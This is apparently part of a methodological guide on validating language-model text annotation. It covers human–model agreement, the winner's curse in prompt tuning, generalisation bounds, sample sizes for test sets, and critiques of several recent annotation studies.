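Agreement on passages tends to be low, even between people. Expert annotators who marked 18 propaganda techniques in news articles reached a gamma of 0.31 with each other before they settled their differences. The best model that Kasner and colleagues tested reached 0.16 with the experts' final labels. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.51 between human annotators who marked translation errors, counting any overlap as a match. Four models reached 0.39 to 0.44 with the humans.

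A model's annotations can be correct even when they overlap little with human ones. Kasner and colleagues judged 216 of the models' annotations without knowing which model had made them, and found half of them fully correct. The correct ones shared only 24% of their characters with the human annotations when the category had to match, and 51% when it did not. The human annotations came from crowd workers on one of the tasks, and only 45% of the 108 that the researchers checked were fully correct. The models and the crowd workers evidently each missed much of what the other found.

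Annotators find it especially hard to agree that a long text contains nothing to mark. On translations of several paragraphs, human annotators agreed on which were free of errors with an F1 of only 0.10. An annotator who hesitates over one minor flaw per page will mark something in nearly every long text, so the chance of a mark grows with length for people, as it does for a model with the any-window rule.

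Models are also poor at reporting positions. Almaghout and colleagues asked for the start and end of each error along with its text, and in at least 80% of cases the positions did not match the quoted words. They instead searched for the quotation and used the first match. This can mark the wrong place if a phrase occurs more than once, so a longer quotation is safer. With sliding windows, the software must also add each window's starting point to the positions and merge passages marked in more than one window.

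### Why windows are not independent observations

Fifty documents split into eight windows each give 400 labels, but these carry far less information than 400 labels from unrelated texts. The windows of one document share an author, a subject and a style, and a model that misunderstands the document will probably mislabel several of them. Overlapping windows also share sentences.

A standard formula for clustered samples gives the number of independent labels that would be equally informative:

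n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of windows, m the number per document and ρ the correlation between errors in the same document. With ρ = 0.3, the 400 windows have an effective sample size of 400 / 3.1 ≈ 129. If the model labelled 90% of the windows correctly, the 95% confidence interval is about ±5 points, compared with ±3 points for 400 separate texts.

Researchers rarely know ρ in advance, but they can avoid the formula by resampling whole documents in the bootstrap. Almaghout and colleagues did the equivalent for translations. They resampled the source texts 10,000 times, kept everything from each text together, and computed human and model agreement on the same draw each time. For the same reason, all the windows of a document belong in the same set when a team divides its labels into development, selection and test sets. If the study draws conclusions about documents, the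 agreement that matters is between document labels, of which there are only 50.

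## Why does tuning a prompt on a few labelled texts inflate the measured agreement?

A researcher who tries several versions of a prompt on the same labelled texts and keeps the best one is partly selecting for luck, because some versions happen to suit those texts. That advantage disappears on the rest of the corpus, so the winning score tends to overstate how well the prompt will do there. Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse. It affects every choice a team makes by comparing scores, including the wording, the order of the examples, the window length and the model.

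Selection bias makes the estimate too high without making the prompt worse. Tuning can also make the prompt itself worse, if the researcher adds rules that cause more errors on new texts. Suppose a tuned prompt scores 85% on the development texts and 75% on new ones, so the estimate was 10 points too high. To tell whether tuning also made the prompt worse, the researcher has to test the original prompt on the same new texts. If the original scores 78%, tuning lowered the score by three points. If it scores 70%, tuning raised the score by five points, although the estimate was still too high.

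### Ten equally good prompts

Suppose a team writes ten prompts, each of which would label 75% of the whole corpus correctly, and scores them on 40 expert-labelled texts. A prompt's score depends on which 40 texts the team happened to draw, and its standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 40) = 0.068

or about 7 points. One prompt may get 27 texts right and another 33, although they are equally good.

The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best of the ten prompts should therefore score about 75 + 1.54 × 6.8 = 85.5%. An exact calculation, which counts only whole numbers of correct texts, gives 85.1%. In 64% of such comparisons, at least one of the ten prompts gets 34 or more of the 40 texts right, and the team would then report at least 85% agreement for a prompt whose true rate is 75%.

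Real prompts do not make independent errors, because they run on the same model and fail on the same hard texts. Each prompt's error has a part common to all ten and a part of its own. If the errors of any two prompts have a correlation of ρ, the common part accounts for a share ρ of the variance. It raises or lowers all ten scores together, so it has no influence on which prompt wins, and it averages out to zero. Only the remaining share, 1 − ρ, inflates the winner's score:

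expected best score ≈ p + m × √(p(1 − p) / n) × √(1 − ρ)

Here p is the true accuracy, n the number of texts, K the number of prompts, and m the average maximum of K standard normal draws. With a true accuracy of 75%, ten prompts, 40 texts and ρ = 0.6, the best score is about 75 + 1.54 × 6.8 × 0.63 = 82%.

| Prompts compared | 40 texts, independent errors | 40 texts, correlation 0.6 | 400 texts, independent errors | 400 texts, correlation 0.6 |
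|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 77% | 76% | 76% |
| 10 | 85% | 82% | 78% | 77% |
| 20 | 87% | 83% | 79% | 78% |

All the prompts in the table have a true accuracy of 75%. Using ten times as many texts cuts the inflation to about a third, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of texts. Going from 10 to 20 prompts increases the inflation by only one or two percentage points.

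Kappa is inflated in the same way. If the two classes are equally common, 75% accuracy corresponds to a kappa of 0.50 and 85% to a kappa of 0.70. Luck can therefore raise a prompt's measured kappa from well below the conventional minimum of 0.667 to just above it.

A small sample also makes it harder to pick the better prompt. If one prompt is truly 80% accurate and another 75%, and their errors correlate at 0.6, the worse one will score higher on 40 texts about one time in five. On 400 texts this happens less than 1% of the time. Choosing by score on 40 texts is still better than choosing at random, even though the winning score is a poor estimate of that prompt's true accuracy.

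### A guarantee for a fixed list

The calculation above gives an average for equally good prompts. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, gives a guarantee for prompts of any quality. For a single prompt chosen in advance, the probability that its score on n random texts misses its true accuracy by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). For K prompts, the probability that at least one score misses by that much is at most K times as large. Setting 2Ke^(−2nt²) equal to a small probability δ and solving for t gives

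t = √(ln(2K/δ) / (2n))

With probability at least 1 − δ, all K scores lie within t of the true values, and that includes the winner's.

For ten prompts and δ = 0.05, t is 27 points with 40 texts and 8.7 points with 400. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 1,200 texts. The margins are wide because they have to hold for every possible accuracy and correlation. K appears inside a logarithm, so adding prompts widens the margin only slightly. With 400 texts, comparing 1,000 prompts instead of ten widens it from 8.7 to 11.5 points.

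The guarantee covers accuracy and other measures that average a score over texts. Kappa and alpha are not such averages, so they need their own calculations. More importantly, the guarantee holds only if the team writes all K prompts before seeing any of their scores.

### Why revising after each look at the errors is worse

Teams usually run a prompt, read the texts it got wrong, add a rule and run it again, rather than scoring a fixed list of prompts once. Each new prompt depends on the labels, so the guarantee has to cover every prompt the team might have written if the results had been different.

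The number of prompts a researcher could end up writing grows quickly with each revision. Suppose the researcher learns only whether each version reached some target score, and uses that result to write the next one. There are two possible second versions, four possible third versions, and about 2⁵⁰ possible prompts over 50 rounds. With 150 texts and δ = 0.05, the margin is 16 points for a fixed list of 50 prompts and 36 points for 50 rounds of revision.

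A researcher who reads the errors can fit a prompt to the labelled texts more closely than one who only compares scores. Suppose a prompt labels 30 of 40 texts correctly, and the researcher revises it ten times, each time adding a rule that corrects one of the ten errors and affects no other text in the corpus. The final prompt scores 100% on the 40 texts but still gets 75% on new ones. The best of ten fixed prompts, each 75% accurate on new texts, would have scored about 85% on the 40.

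Revising a prompt after reading its errors is usually worthwhile, because a rule written for one error often corrects the same kind of error elsewhere. But a rule that fits only a single text also raises the development score, so a higher score doesn't show whether the rule generalises. Gains from both kinds of rule accumulate because each revision starts from the best version so far.

### What else a prompt can fit

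A tuned prompt can fit four different things, and a fresh test reveals only some of them.

| What the prompt has fitted | Example from labelling protest reports | Score on new texts from the same source, labelled by the same expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | A wording that happens to suit these 40 reports | Falls |
| Single texts | "A report that mentions a brass band is about a festival" | Falls |
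| One expert's habits | "Count vigils", because this expert always does | Stays high |
| One kind of text | "Police cordons mean a protest", which is true in one city's newspapers | Stays high |

In *TextReg*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe how automatic prompt optimisers, in which a language model criticises a prompt's failures and rewrites the prompt, can add rules written for single texts. For an object-counting task, they contrast a broad rule, to list each item before counting, with a narrow one on how to classify tomatoes, which corrects one training question and is irrelevant to nearly all others. They define a prompt's inefficiency as its length in tokens multiplied by 1 − s, where s is the average share of inputs to which its rules apply. A 400-token prompt with s = 0.8 scores 80, and a 1,200-token prompt with s = 0.3 scores 840. They use this measure as a way of thinking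 about prompts and do not calculate it for real ones.

If a single expert labelled both the development and test texts, a prompt that reproduces the expert's mistakes and private conventions scores well on both. Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu (2026) faced this risk in *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse*, which examines whether passages in Bayesian cognitive science treat Bayesian models as descriptions of what minds do or only as useful mathematics. One expert labelled 251 quotations from 15 articles. The researchers could not recruit a second expert trained on the codebook, so they could not estimate human-human agreement or check which of the expert's choices another specialist would share.

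Kucuk and colleagues also show how a prompt can raise agreement without improving the labels. Earlier versions of their prompt told the models which category was the default and roughly how common each one was. When they removed these hints, their agreement score dropped by about 0.04. A test set would not have exposed the problem, because its labels had much the same distribution.

The scoring scheme allowed another shortcut. The models had to place each passage in one of seven bands on a 0–100 scale and then choose a position within the band. With one early prompt, they chose the exact middle of the band 99% of the time and reached 0.807 on test quotations. With the final prompt, they used the whole of each band and reached 0.763. Both shortcuts had raised the agreement score, so they could not be detected from the score alone. The expert found them between rounds by inspecting samples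 of the models' answers and checking the prompt for circular cues.

*Texts unlike the development set.* The 251 quotations came from 15 articles that the expert had read. Kucuk and colleagues then used the prompt on 6,858 quotations that language models, rather than the expert, had picked out of 210 articles. The test score applies to the larger collection only if its quotations resemble the expert's. As a partial check, the expert reviewed 100 of the new labels and found no systematic departures from the codebook.

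### The ten conversations behind a rise from 0.22 to 0.89

In the goal-setting study, Fang and colleagues raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.222 to 0.894 by revising the prompt. They measured the first figure on ten conversations but do not state what data they used for the second.

The published alpha of 0.894 probably comes from the same ten conversations on which Fang and colleagues had studied the prompt's errors while rewriting it. The expert scored two of these conversations 0, six of them 1 and two of them 2. If the final prompt matched the expert on nine and was one point off on one of the six that scored 1, alpha would be 1 − 0.1 / 0.942 = 0.894, which matches the published figure to three decimals. A larger sample could produce the same number by coincidence.

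On that reading, the result is nine matches out of ten, and the Wilson interval for the match rate runs from 60% to 98%. One more error of a single point would have lowered alpha to about 0.81. Even the Wilson interval is too optimistic, because it is valid only if nobody tuned the prompt on these texts.

Most of the improvement is probably still real. The first prompt did not contain the rubric and the last one did, and luck alone is very unlikely to turn three matches into nine. The final level of agreement is uncertain. An alpha of 0.894 would put the model on a par with the human annotators in the pilot, but ten conversations are too few to show that.

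### Two prompts that tied on 24 texts

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) scored both the tuned and the untuned prompts on new texts, a comparison that many reports of prompt tuning lack. The task was to decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat acted as a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert, and a fixed set of rules combined their verdicts. An optimiser read the failures and rewrote one role's prompt at a time. Ji used 24 texts for development and 30 more to select prompts during the search, then scored the results on 120 new texts from six datasets.

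| Prompts | 24 development texts | 120 new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 62.5% | 53.3% |
| Tuned, starting with the sceptic | 66.7% | 59.2% |
| Tuned, starting with the domain expert | 66.7% | 50.8% |

On the development texts, each tuned version got 16 of 24 right and the untuned one got 15, so the apparent gain was only one text. The two tuned versions tied on these texts, but their final scores differed by eight points.

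All three scores fell on the new texts. The untuned prompts fell 9.2 points, which cannot come from tuning. The standard error on 24 texts is about 10 points, so the development texts may have been easier than average. The domain-expert version fell 6.7 points more than the untuned one, and the sceptic version fell 1.7 points less. Without the untuned prompts for comparison, the full drop in both of these versions would have looked like overfitting.

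Ji calls the result severe overfitting, but the evidence that tuning made the prompt worse doesn't support so strong a claim. The domain-expert version ended only three texts behind the untuned one, and repeated runs of the untuned prompts varied by about four texts. There is much better evidence that 24 texts were too few to choose between the tuned versions. The sceptic version correctly labelled every text that any other version did, including ten of the 120 that the domain-expert version got wrong. If those 120 texts are typical, about one in eight random sets of 24 would contain no text on which the sceptic version beats the domain-expert one.

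The sceptic version corrected seven of the untuned version's errors and introduced no new ones. Taken alone, that difference is statistically significant (p = 0.016), but Ji had tested seven alternatives, and correcting for that raises the p-value to about 0.11. Ji had in effect used the 120 texts to select the best prompt, so its score of 59.2% on those texts is likely to be too high. On another 120 texts the gain was 5.0 points, which makes a small real improvement likely. In the first set, the untuned system had declined to answer on all seven corrected texts, which Ji's scoring counted as errors. The tuned prompt apparently made the system answer more often, and there is no sign that it judged the evidence better.

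In these results, the untuned and sceptic versions differed on only seven of 120 texts, which suggests that the errors of related prompts have a correlation of about 0.89. At that level, the best of ten equally good prompts on 40 texts would show about 78.5% instead of 82%. If the researcher selects from a fixed list, small variations on one prompt therefore inflate the score less than very different prompts do.

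### Other tests on new texts

Kucuk and colleagues split their 251 quotations into 151 for tuning, 50 for a first check and 50 for testing. An AI agent proposed changes to the prompt and kept those that raised agreement on the 151 without breaking any of several rules. It made more than 50 attempts over 12 rounds. Agreement, scored by combining Krippendorff's alpha with an intraclass correlation, was 0.791 on the tuning quotations, 0.812 on the first check and 0.763 on the test.

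The agent had not tuned the prompt on either set of 50, so the drop from 0.812 to 0.763 does not show overfitting. The two scores average 0.788, almost the same as the tuning score. Kucuk and colleagues attribute the difference to the small number of quotations, which is plausible. However, they scored earlier rounds on the test quotations and revised the rules between rounds, so the test set was not entirely fresh by the end. They call the result internal validation, which is fair.

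Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tuned prompts for labelling online comments as hate speech or not. An optimiser ran for 200 steps with Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one run it only maximised accuracy. In three others it also penalised prompts that a language model found improbable, which favours short and natural wording. These three runs differed in the task description that the language model received when judging how probable a prompt was.

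| Prompt | Error on tuning texts | Error on test texts |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, one line | 17.5% to 20.0% | 14.5% |
| Tuned for accuracy | 8.7% | 14.1% |
| Tuned with penalty, no task description | 13.3% | 14.9% |
| Tuned with penalty, short task description | 13.1% | 11.2% |
| Tuned with penalty, optimised task description | 13.3% | 10.4% |

Tuning for accuracy roughly halved the error on the tuning texts but barely changed it on the test texts, so the accuracy measured on the tuning texts was much too high. The tuned prompt had grown into a long definition with a list of protected characteristics and a requirement of harmful intent, but it was no better or worse than a one-line prompt that a person had written.

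Two of the three penalised prompts did better on the test, but the 95% confidence intervals of all the test errors overlap. The prompt with an error of 11.2% is "Is this hate speech?", and the handwritten one, at 14.5%, is almost the same question. A three-point gap between such similar questions suggests that differences of this size are weak evidence about whether the penalty helps.

Fu and colleagues give the strongest evidence that optimised prompts can be worse than plain ones. They tuned prompts on logic puzzles about three objects, puzzles that track three swapped objects, and school mathematics. They then tested the prompts on five- and seven-object versions of the puzzles and on two other sets of arithmetic questions. For comparison, they used a fixed prompt that asks the model to reason step by step. Across four small test models and six tests, the fixed prompt beat the prompts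 from TextGrad, a popular optimiser, in 14 of 24 comparisons, lost in seven and tied in three.

Some of the losses were large. On Phi-3.5-mini, the plain prompt got 57.0% on five-object logic puzzles and TextGrad's prompts got 46.1%. REVOLVE, another optimiser, did worse than the plain prompt on all six tests with that model. But on Llama 3.1, TextGrad's prompts got 66.7% on the seven-object tracking puzzles and the plain prompt got 48.5%. Fu and colleagues built an optimiser that discards feedback tied to single examples and discourages changes that make a prompt longer or narrower. It beat TextGrad in most comparisons, by up to 11.8 points, which supports their view that long lists of narrow rules cause the losses.

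The prompts were tuned on a different model from the four tested, so some of the damage may come from the change of model as well as from the harder questions. The tests also used reasoning puzzles and small models, and nobody has run an equally broad comparison on annotation.

Agreement is not always visibly lower on new texts than on the texts used for automatic tuning. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026), an automated loop used 150 hospital discharge notes to refine three prompt variants for extracting information from such notes. The median kappa was nearly the same on 150 other notes, which the researchers scored only once, and slightly lower on samples of 1,000 and 5,000. These kappas measure how far the prompts agreed with one another, so they are weak evidence about agreement with experts, but they suggest that 150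 texts can be enough for some uses of tuning.

### Do short prompts have room to overfit?

Some researchers argue that prompts overfit very little, because a few words cannot store much information about the training data. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, tested this with CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to short text descriptions. To imitate a prompt engineer who tunes too much, they built each description one token at a time, adding whichever of 49,408 tokens most improved accuracy on labelled images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the best of these searches had an error of 2.3% on the training images and 2.8% on new ones. When they replaced some of the training labels with random ones, accuracy on the training and test images fell together, because the prompts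 could not fit the wrong labels.

Prompt length matters because the bound for a fixed list grows with ln K, where K is the number of prompts compared. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^L different prompts of L tokens, so a search over all of them compares K = V^L prompts. Each extra token adds ln V, about 10.8 here, to ln K.

| Prompts the search could have chosen | ln K | Labelled texts for a margin of 10 points |
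|---|---|---|
| Ten, all written in advance | 2.3 | 300 |
| Any prompt of 20 tokens | 216 | 11,000 |
| Any prompt of 500 tokens | 5,404 | 270,000 |

This count gives nonsense prompts the same weight as sensible instructions, so it is much too pessimistic. Akinwande and colleagues therefore replaced L ln V with the negative log-probability that a language model gives the prompt, which is much smaller for natural wording. For a handwritten prompt on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, they guaranteed an error below 31.9%, and the measured error was 25.6%.

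Their low rates of overfitting came from tens of thousands of labelled images. With only 20 images per class on CIFAR-10 (200 in all), the training error was 2.0% and the test error 13.8%, and the guarantee weakened to only that the error would be below 63.4%. An annotation project with 200 labelled texts is much closer to this case, and its prompts are much longer. A prompt that contains labelled texts can even store their labels directly, which CLIP's short descriptions could not do.

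Madras and colleagues tried to obtain useful guarantees from 150 to 300 texts. They told the language model that the prompt was for detecting hate speech, which made sensible prompts more probable. "Is this hate speech?" then had a negative log-probability of 17.4, as if the optimiser had chosen it from about 36 million prompts. The prompt they tuned for accuracy had a negative log-probability of 83.3. Their best guarantee, at 90% confidence, was an error below 46.8%, while the error they measured was 11.2%. A 46.8% error is hardly better than guessing on a yes-no label, and they accept that the bound is too loose to use.

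In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied when agreement on the labelled texts is guaranteed to carry over to new ones. They proved that if the guarantee has to hold for every model and every kind of text, the number of labelled texts must grow in proportion to the number of tokens in the prompt. Their proof uses a model in which, for every possible sample of texts, some prompt gives the right answers on that sample and wrong answers almost everywhere else. By their formula, with 300 labelled texts and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, such a prompt needs only about 120 tokens.

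Nobody would train a model to behave like that, so the theorem describes the worst case and gives no estimate for a real annotator model. The formula of Yu and colleagues requires about 180,000 texts to guarantee a margin of 10 points for any 20-token prompt, which is even more cautious than the simple count above. The hate-speech and image experiments are better guides to practice. In both, there were gaps of 5 to 12 points between the tuning texts and new texts when the search used a few hundred labels or fewer.

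In these calculations, prompt length matters only where the researcher chose the words by their effect on the labels. If experts write a 3,000-token codebook before anyone runs it, the team is testing one prompt, so K = 1 and about 185 labelled texts guarantee a margin of 10 points. If the team then revises the codebook rule by rule against those same texts, the guarantee no longer applies. To measure the revised version's accuracy, the team has to score it on labelled texts that it did not use for the revisions.

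## How can a prompt be developed and tested when expert labels are scarce?

A team with few expert labels has to divide them between improving the prompt and testing it. If the team already has a good codebook, it should probably try it unchanged as the prompt first, revise it only if the results are too poor for the study, and keep most of the labels for the test.

### Two ways to spend 300 labels

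Fang and colleagues use a different set for each of three stages. The researcher revises the prompt freely on the development set (Explore), compares a short list of frozen prompts on the selection set (Select), and scores the best prompt once on the test set (Evaluate).

Fang and colleagues also advise setting a target level of agreement before developing or testing the prompt, based on what the study needs, such as a reliable comparison between two groups. A researcher who reaches the target can stop revising the prompt.

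McLaren and colleagues offer a simpler alternative, which is to give the model the human annotators' codebook word for word, including its examples. The team then has no prompt to develop, so it can use every label for testing, and the model works from the same instructions as the human annotators.

| | Three stages | Codebook unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | 45 | 0 |
| Select | 180 | 0 |
| Test | 75 | 300 |
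| 95% interval if the test score is 85% | 76% to 92% | 81% to 89% |
| Expected test texts from a class with 10% prevalence | 7 or 8 | 30 |

The three-stage scheme is worth the effort if tuning adds several points of accuracy. Rewriting a prompt that lacks the rubric can add that much, as it did in the goal-setting study. Revising a full set of guidelines usually adds less, and Kim and colleagues typically gained only 0.01 to 0.03 in F1. But a codebook that works only for people who attended the training sessions needs revising before any model can follow it. When Törnberg compared human coders of populism with a model, the differences revealed assumptions that the coders shared but had never written down.

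A team that keeps the codebook fixed still has to choose a model and a prompt style. McLaren and colleagues recommend choosing the model first, because F1 differed by more than 0.15 between models in their tests, and trying different prompt styles last. If a team scores six equally good models on all 300 texts and reports the best score, that score will be about two points too high on average.

A compromise is to use 60 labels for development and 240 for testing, and to score only the original codebook and the revised prompt on the test texts. If the team commits in advance to using the revised prompt, its test score has no selection bias, and comparing it with the codebook's score shows whether the revision helped. If the team instead keeps whichever prompt scores higher, that score will be inflated by less than one percentage point on average, assuming the two prompts are equally good and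 their errors correlate at 0.6. This inflation is small compared with the 95% interval around a score of 85%, which extends about five points either side. With fewer than about 100 labels, this split leaves too few test texts, and the unchanged codebook is the better choice.

### How many test texts are enough?

To estimate a percentage p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, a team needs about

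n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

randomly chosen texts. For an expected agreement of 85% and a margin of 5 points, that is 3.84 × 0.1275 / 0.0025 ≈ 196.

| Expected agreement | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 73 | 289 | 801 |
| 85% | 49 | 196 | 545 |
| 95% | 19 | 73 | 203 |

The figures for 95% are optimistic because this formula is less accurate near 100%. Halving the margin takes four times as many texts, so a team with one expert can rarely get the margin below 5 points.

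Corpus size barely affects the number of test texts needed unless the corpus is small. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a study of how the English verb "consider" is used, corrects for corpus size with n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1) / N), where n₀ is the result of the first formula and N is the number of texts in the corpus. For a corpus of 2,000 texts, the correction reduces 196 test texts to 179. The study recommends a margin of error of 1 percentage point. At an expected accuracy of 96%, this requires 1,476 test texts, or 1,286 if the corpus contains 10,000, and few projects could obtain that many expert labels.

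### Finding enough cases of a rare class

A team needs enough positive texts to estimate recall. At 10% prevalence, it has to label about 500 random texts to find 50 positives on average, and about 620 to be 95% sure of finding that many. With 50 positives and a recall of about 85%, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 73% to 92%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that estimating a recall of 0.90 to within 5 points takes 99 positives, even at 90% confidence. That means labeling 396 texts at 25% prevalence, and it would take 990 at 10%.

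Törnberg gives 20 to 30 texts per category as a practical minimum. If the model finds 21 of 25 positives, the interval for recall is 65% to 94%, so a sample of this size is enough to detect a model that fails badly but not to distinguish a good model from a mediocre one.

Sampling documents based on the model's labels, then correcting for the unequal sampling rates, requires fewer expert labels. Suppose a model flags 1,300 of 10,000 news reports as describing protests. An expert labels 100 random flagged reports and 100 random unflagged ones.

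| | Labelled | Protests found | Reports each one represents | Estimated protests in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 65 | 13 | 845 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 2 | 87 | 174 |

The expert finds 67 protests, whereas a random sample of 200 would contain about 20. Without weights, recall would appear to be 65 / 67 = 97%, but with them it is 845 / 1,019 = 83%. The team can also use the weighted counts to fill in a confusion matrix and calculate kappa at the corpus's real prevalence.

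The recall estimate depends heavily on the two missed protests. If the expert had found only one, estimated recall would have been 91%, and with three it would have been 76%. The team can reduce this uncertainty by labelling more unflagged reports, especially those likely to describe protests. It could put all unflagged reports that mention a crowd, a march or a rally in a third group, sample that group heavily and give it its own weight.

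*The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of how personalised AI scenarios affect people's sense of distant policy risks, used this kind of sampling for a category that its model assigned to 10.3% of responses. Two people, who did not see the model's labels, labelled 100 random responses and 100 others, 55 of which a draft prompt had put in the category. Because choosing texts by a model's label can inflate agreement with that model, the study also reports agreement on the random 100 alone. Each rater found only 9 to 13 positive cases in that sample, so the intervals are wide. The two figures together are more informative than either one, though weights would have let the researchers combine them.

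### Keeping related texts in the same set

A test can overstate accuracy if its texts share a speaker, author or event with the development texts. Teams should therefore put all texts that share one of these in the same set, just as they should with windows from a single document.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tuned prompts to detect facts missing from clinical notes. They had 500 pairs of notes from 117 consultations, each pair containing one complete note and one with an error. In 45 cases, the notes with errors in two pairs lacked the same fact, which had been removed more thoroughly from one than from the other. A random split by pair could have placed one version in the tuning set and the other in the test set, so they split the data by consultation. They used 65 consultations for tuning and 47 for testing, and fixed the 47 before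 they began searching for prompts. They also excluded five pairs because an earlier round of tuning had used their consultations.

The right unit for splitting the labelled texts depends on where the team will use the prompt. If the corpus contains many speeches by each of 200 politicians, and the expert has labelled speeches by 30 of them, the team should split by politician, because most of the corpus comes from politicians whose speeches the prompt's writer has never read. If the team will label next year's news with a prompt developed on this year's, it should test on the latest labelled period. Törnberg notes that a model may do worse on texts written after its training data ends, and recommends validating separately on texts from before and after that date.

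With few labels, splitting by author or document can leave only a handful of independent units in the test set. For example, splitting fifteen long interviews three ways would leave three or four for testing. In that case, using the codebook unchanged is attractive because the team can test on all fifteen.

### Comparing two prompts on the same texts

Two prompts should be compared on the same test texts, because the difficulty of the texts then affects both scores equally. Suppose one prompt is 80% accurate, the other is 85% accurate, and only one of them is right on 15% of the texts. If both label the same 180 texts, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 2.9 percentage points. If each labels a separate set of 180, the standard error is 4.0 points.

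Overall scores can hide changes in individual answers. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) therefore count recoveries, the texts that a new prompt corrects, and regressions, the texts that it newly gets wrong. Net gain is recoveries minus regressions, and churn is their sum. In one test, GPT-4o mini classified 49 statements as hearsay or not under US law. The tuned prompt had 8 recoveries and 9 regressions, a net loss of one statement despite 17 changed answers. The same prompt had gained 12 points on the texts used to select it.

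Across 17 tuned prompts, the average gain was 7.9 points on the selection texts and 5.2 on the test texts. The models are older and most of the tasks are not annotation, but labelling studies show the same pattern. When Mitra and Mahmud gave the optimiser access to the test examples, accuracy reached 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when the examples stayed hidden.

When two prompts are tested on the same texts, only the texts they label differently provide evidence about which prompt is better. If the new prompt corrects five of the old prompt's errors and adds none, the exact two-sided p-value is 0.06. With six corrections, it is 0.03. So the difference between two prompts cannot be significant at the 5% level if they label fewer than six texts differently, however large the test set is.

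A team can also save expert time by running both prompts on 1,000 unlabelled texts and asking the expert to label only those on which the prompts differ, without showing which prompt gave which answer. Suppose there are 70 such texts on a yes-no task, and the new prompt is right on 45 and the old one on 25. The new prompt is then 2 points more accurate on the full 1,000 (p ≈ 0.02), and the expert has read only 70. These labels measure the difference between the prompts but do not show how accurate either one is, because they leave out every text on which the prompts agreed. They also become development data if the team uses them to revise the prompt.

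Recording which texts each prompt gets wrong can also show when rewording has stopped being useful. In Ji's study of whether evidence supports a claim, the system mislabeled 49 of the 120 test texts under the original prompts and all seven alternatives. In 40 of those, it rejected a claim that the evidence supported. More labels would have been better used to compare models or clarify what counts as support.

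### Why cross-validation does not rescue a hand-written prompt

Machine learning researchers often use cross-validation when a dataset is small. They divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until they have tested on every part. This works because training starts afresh each time, so no model is tested on data it was trained on.

A hand-written prompt is not refitted for each part of the data, as a trained model is in cross-validation. Fang and colleagues point out that the language model's parameters stay fixed, so the same prompt gives a text the same label whichever part it belongs to, apart from random variation between runs. If 300 texts are divided into five parts of 60, the average of the five scores is exactly the score on all 300. The person who wrote the prompt has also read the errors in every part, and dividing the texts afterwards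 cannot undo that.

A team with 300 labelled texts can cross-validate an automatic optimiser. It runs the optimiser five times from the same starting prompt, each time tuning on 240 texts and scoring the resulting prompt on a different 60. Each run may produce a different prompt, so the average score estimates how well the tuning procedure works with 240 labels. The team then runs the optimiser once more on all 300 texts and uses that prompt. The cross-validated score is a fair guide to its accuracy, though usually slightly too low.

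The estimate is valid only if every choice that depends on the labels, including the model, examples and number of rounds, is made inside each run, and if the starting prompt was not based on reading the 300 texts. Kucuk and colleagues could not have used this method in the project as they ran it, because their expert inspected results and changed the rules between the agent's rounds.

### A study that kept only its best questions

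In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied how thoroughly computational linguistics papers report their human evaluations. They coded 284 papers by hand and used GPT-4o mini to code the rest of a collection of 1,891. They refined the prompts on 26 papers and appear to have used the same 26 to choose GPT-4o mini over two larger models. They then compared the model's answers to 31 questions with human answers on 125 other papers, and reported its results only for the 13 questions on which its accuracy was above 75%.

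Separating the 26 papers from the 125 was sound, but the cut-off then used the test results to select questions. A question on which the model is truly 74% accurate has about a 42% chance of passing on 125 papers, and its measured accuracy when it passes averages about 78%. Four of the 13 questions scored between 76% and 78%, so their figures are probably a little too high. Four others scored between 72% and 74% and may have missed the cut-off by chance. The cut-off made almost no difference for questions that scored above 90%.

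The larger problem is that a cut-off on accuracy favours questions that almost always have the same answer. Mei and colleagues published how often the hand-coded papers reported each item, so we can calculate how accurate a program that always answered "no" would have been on eight of the 13 questions.

| Does the paper report this? | GPT-4o mini | Always "no" (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| A power analysis (a calculation of the sample size needed) | 100% | 100% |
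| Standard errors or confidence intervals | 94% | 90% |
| Filtering of poor-quality labels | 90% | 94% |
| Ethics review | 88% | 89% |
| Restrictions on who could be an annotator | 83% | 86% |
| Earlier work that justifies the evaluation criteria | 81% | 74% |
| Payment of annotators | 78% | 71% |
| Agreement between annotators | 78% | 54% |

On four of the eight questions, the model did no better than always giving the same answer. It was most clearly useful for judging whether a paper reports agreement between annotators, though its score on that question was among the lowest to pass. None of the 284 papers used a power analysis, so the model's 100% accuracy on that question does not show that it would recognise one.

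Mei and colleagues treat the model's labels as a supplement to their hand-coded results and publish the accuracy of all 31 questions, so readers can judge the selection. They could have reported an unbiased accuracy for the retained questions by choosing them on half of the 125 papers and measuring accuracy on the other half, though the confidence intervals would have been wider. Kappa, or a comparison with the accuracy of always giving a question's most common answer, would have been a better filter than a fixed accuracy threshold.

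### What can be checked without expert labels

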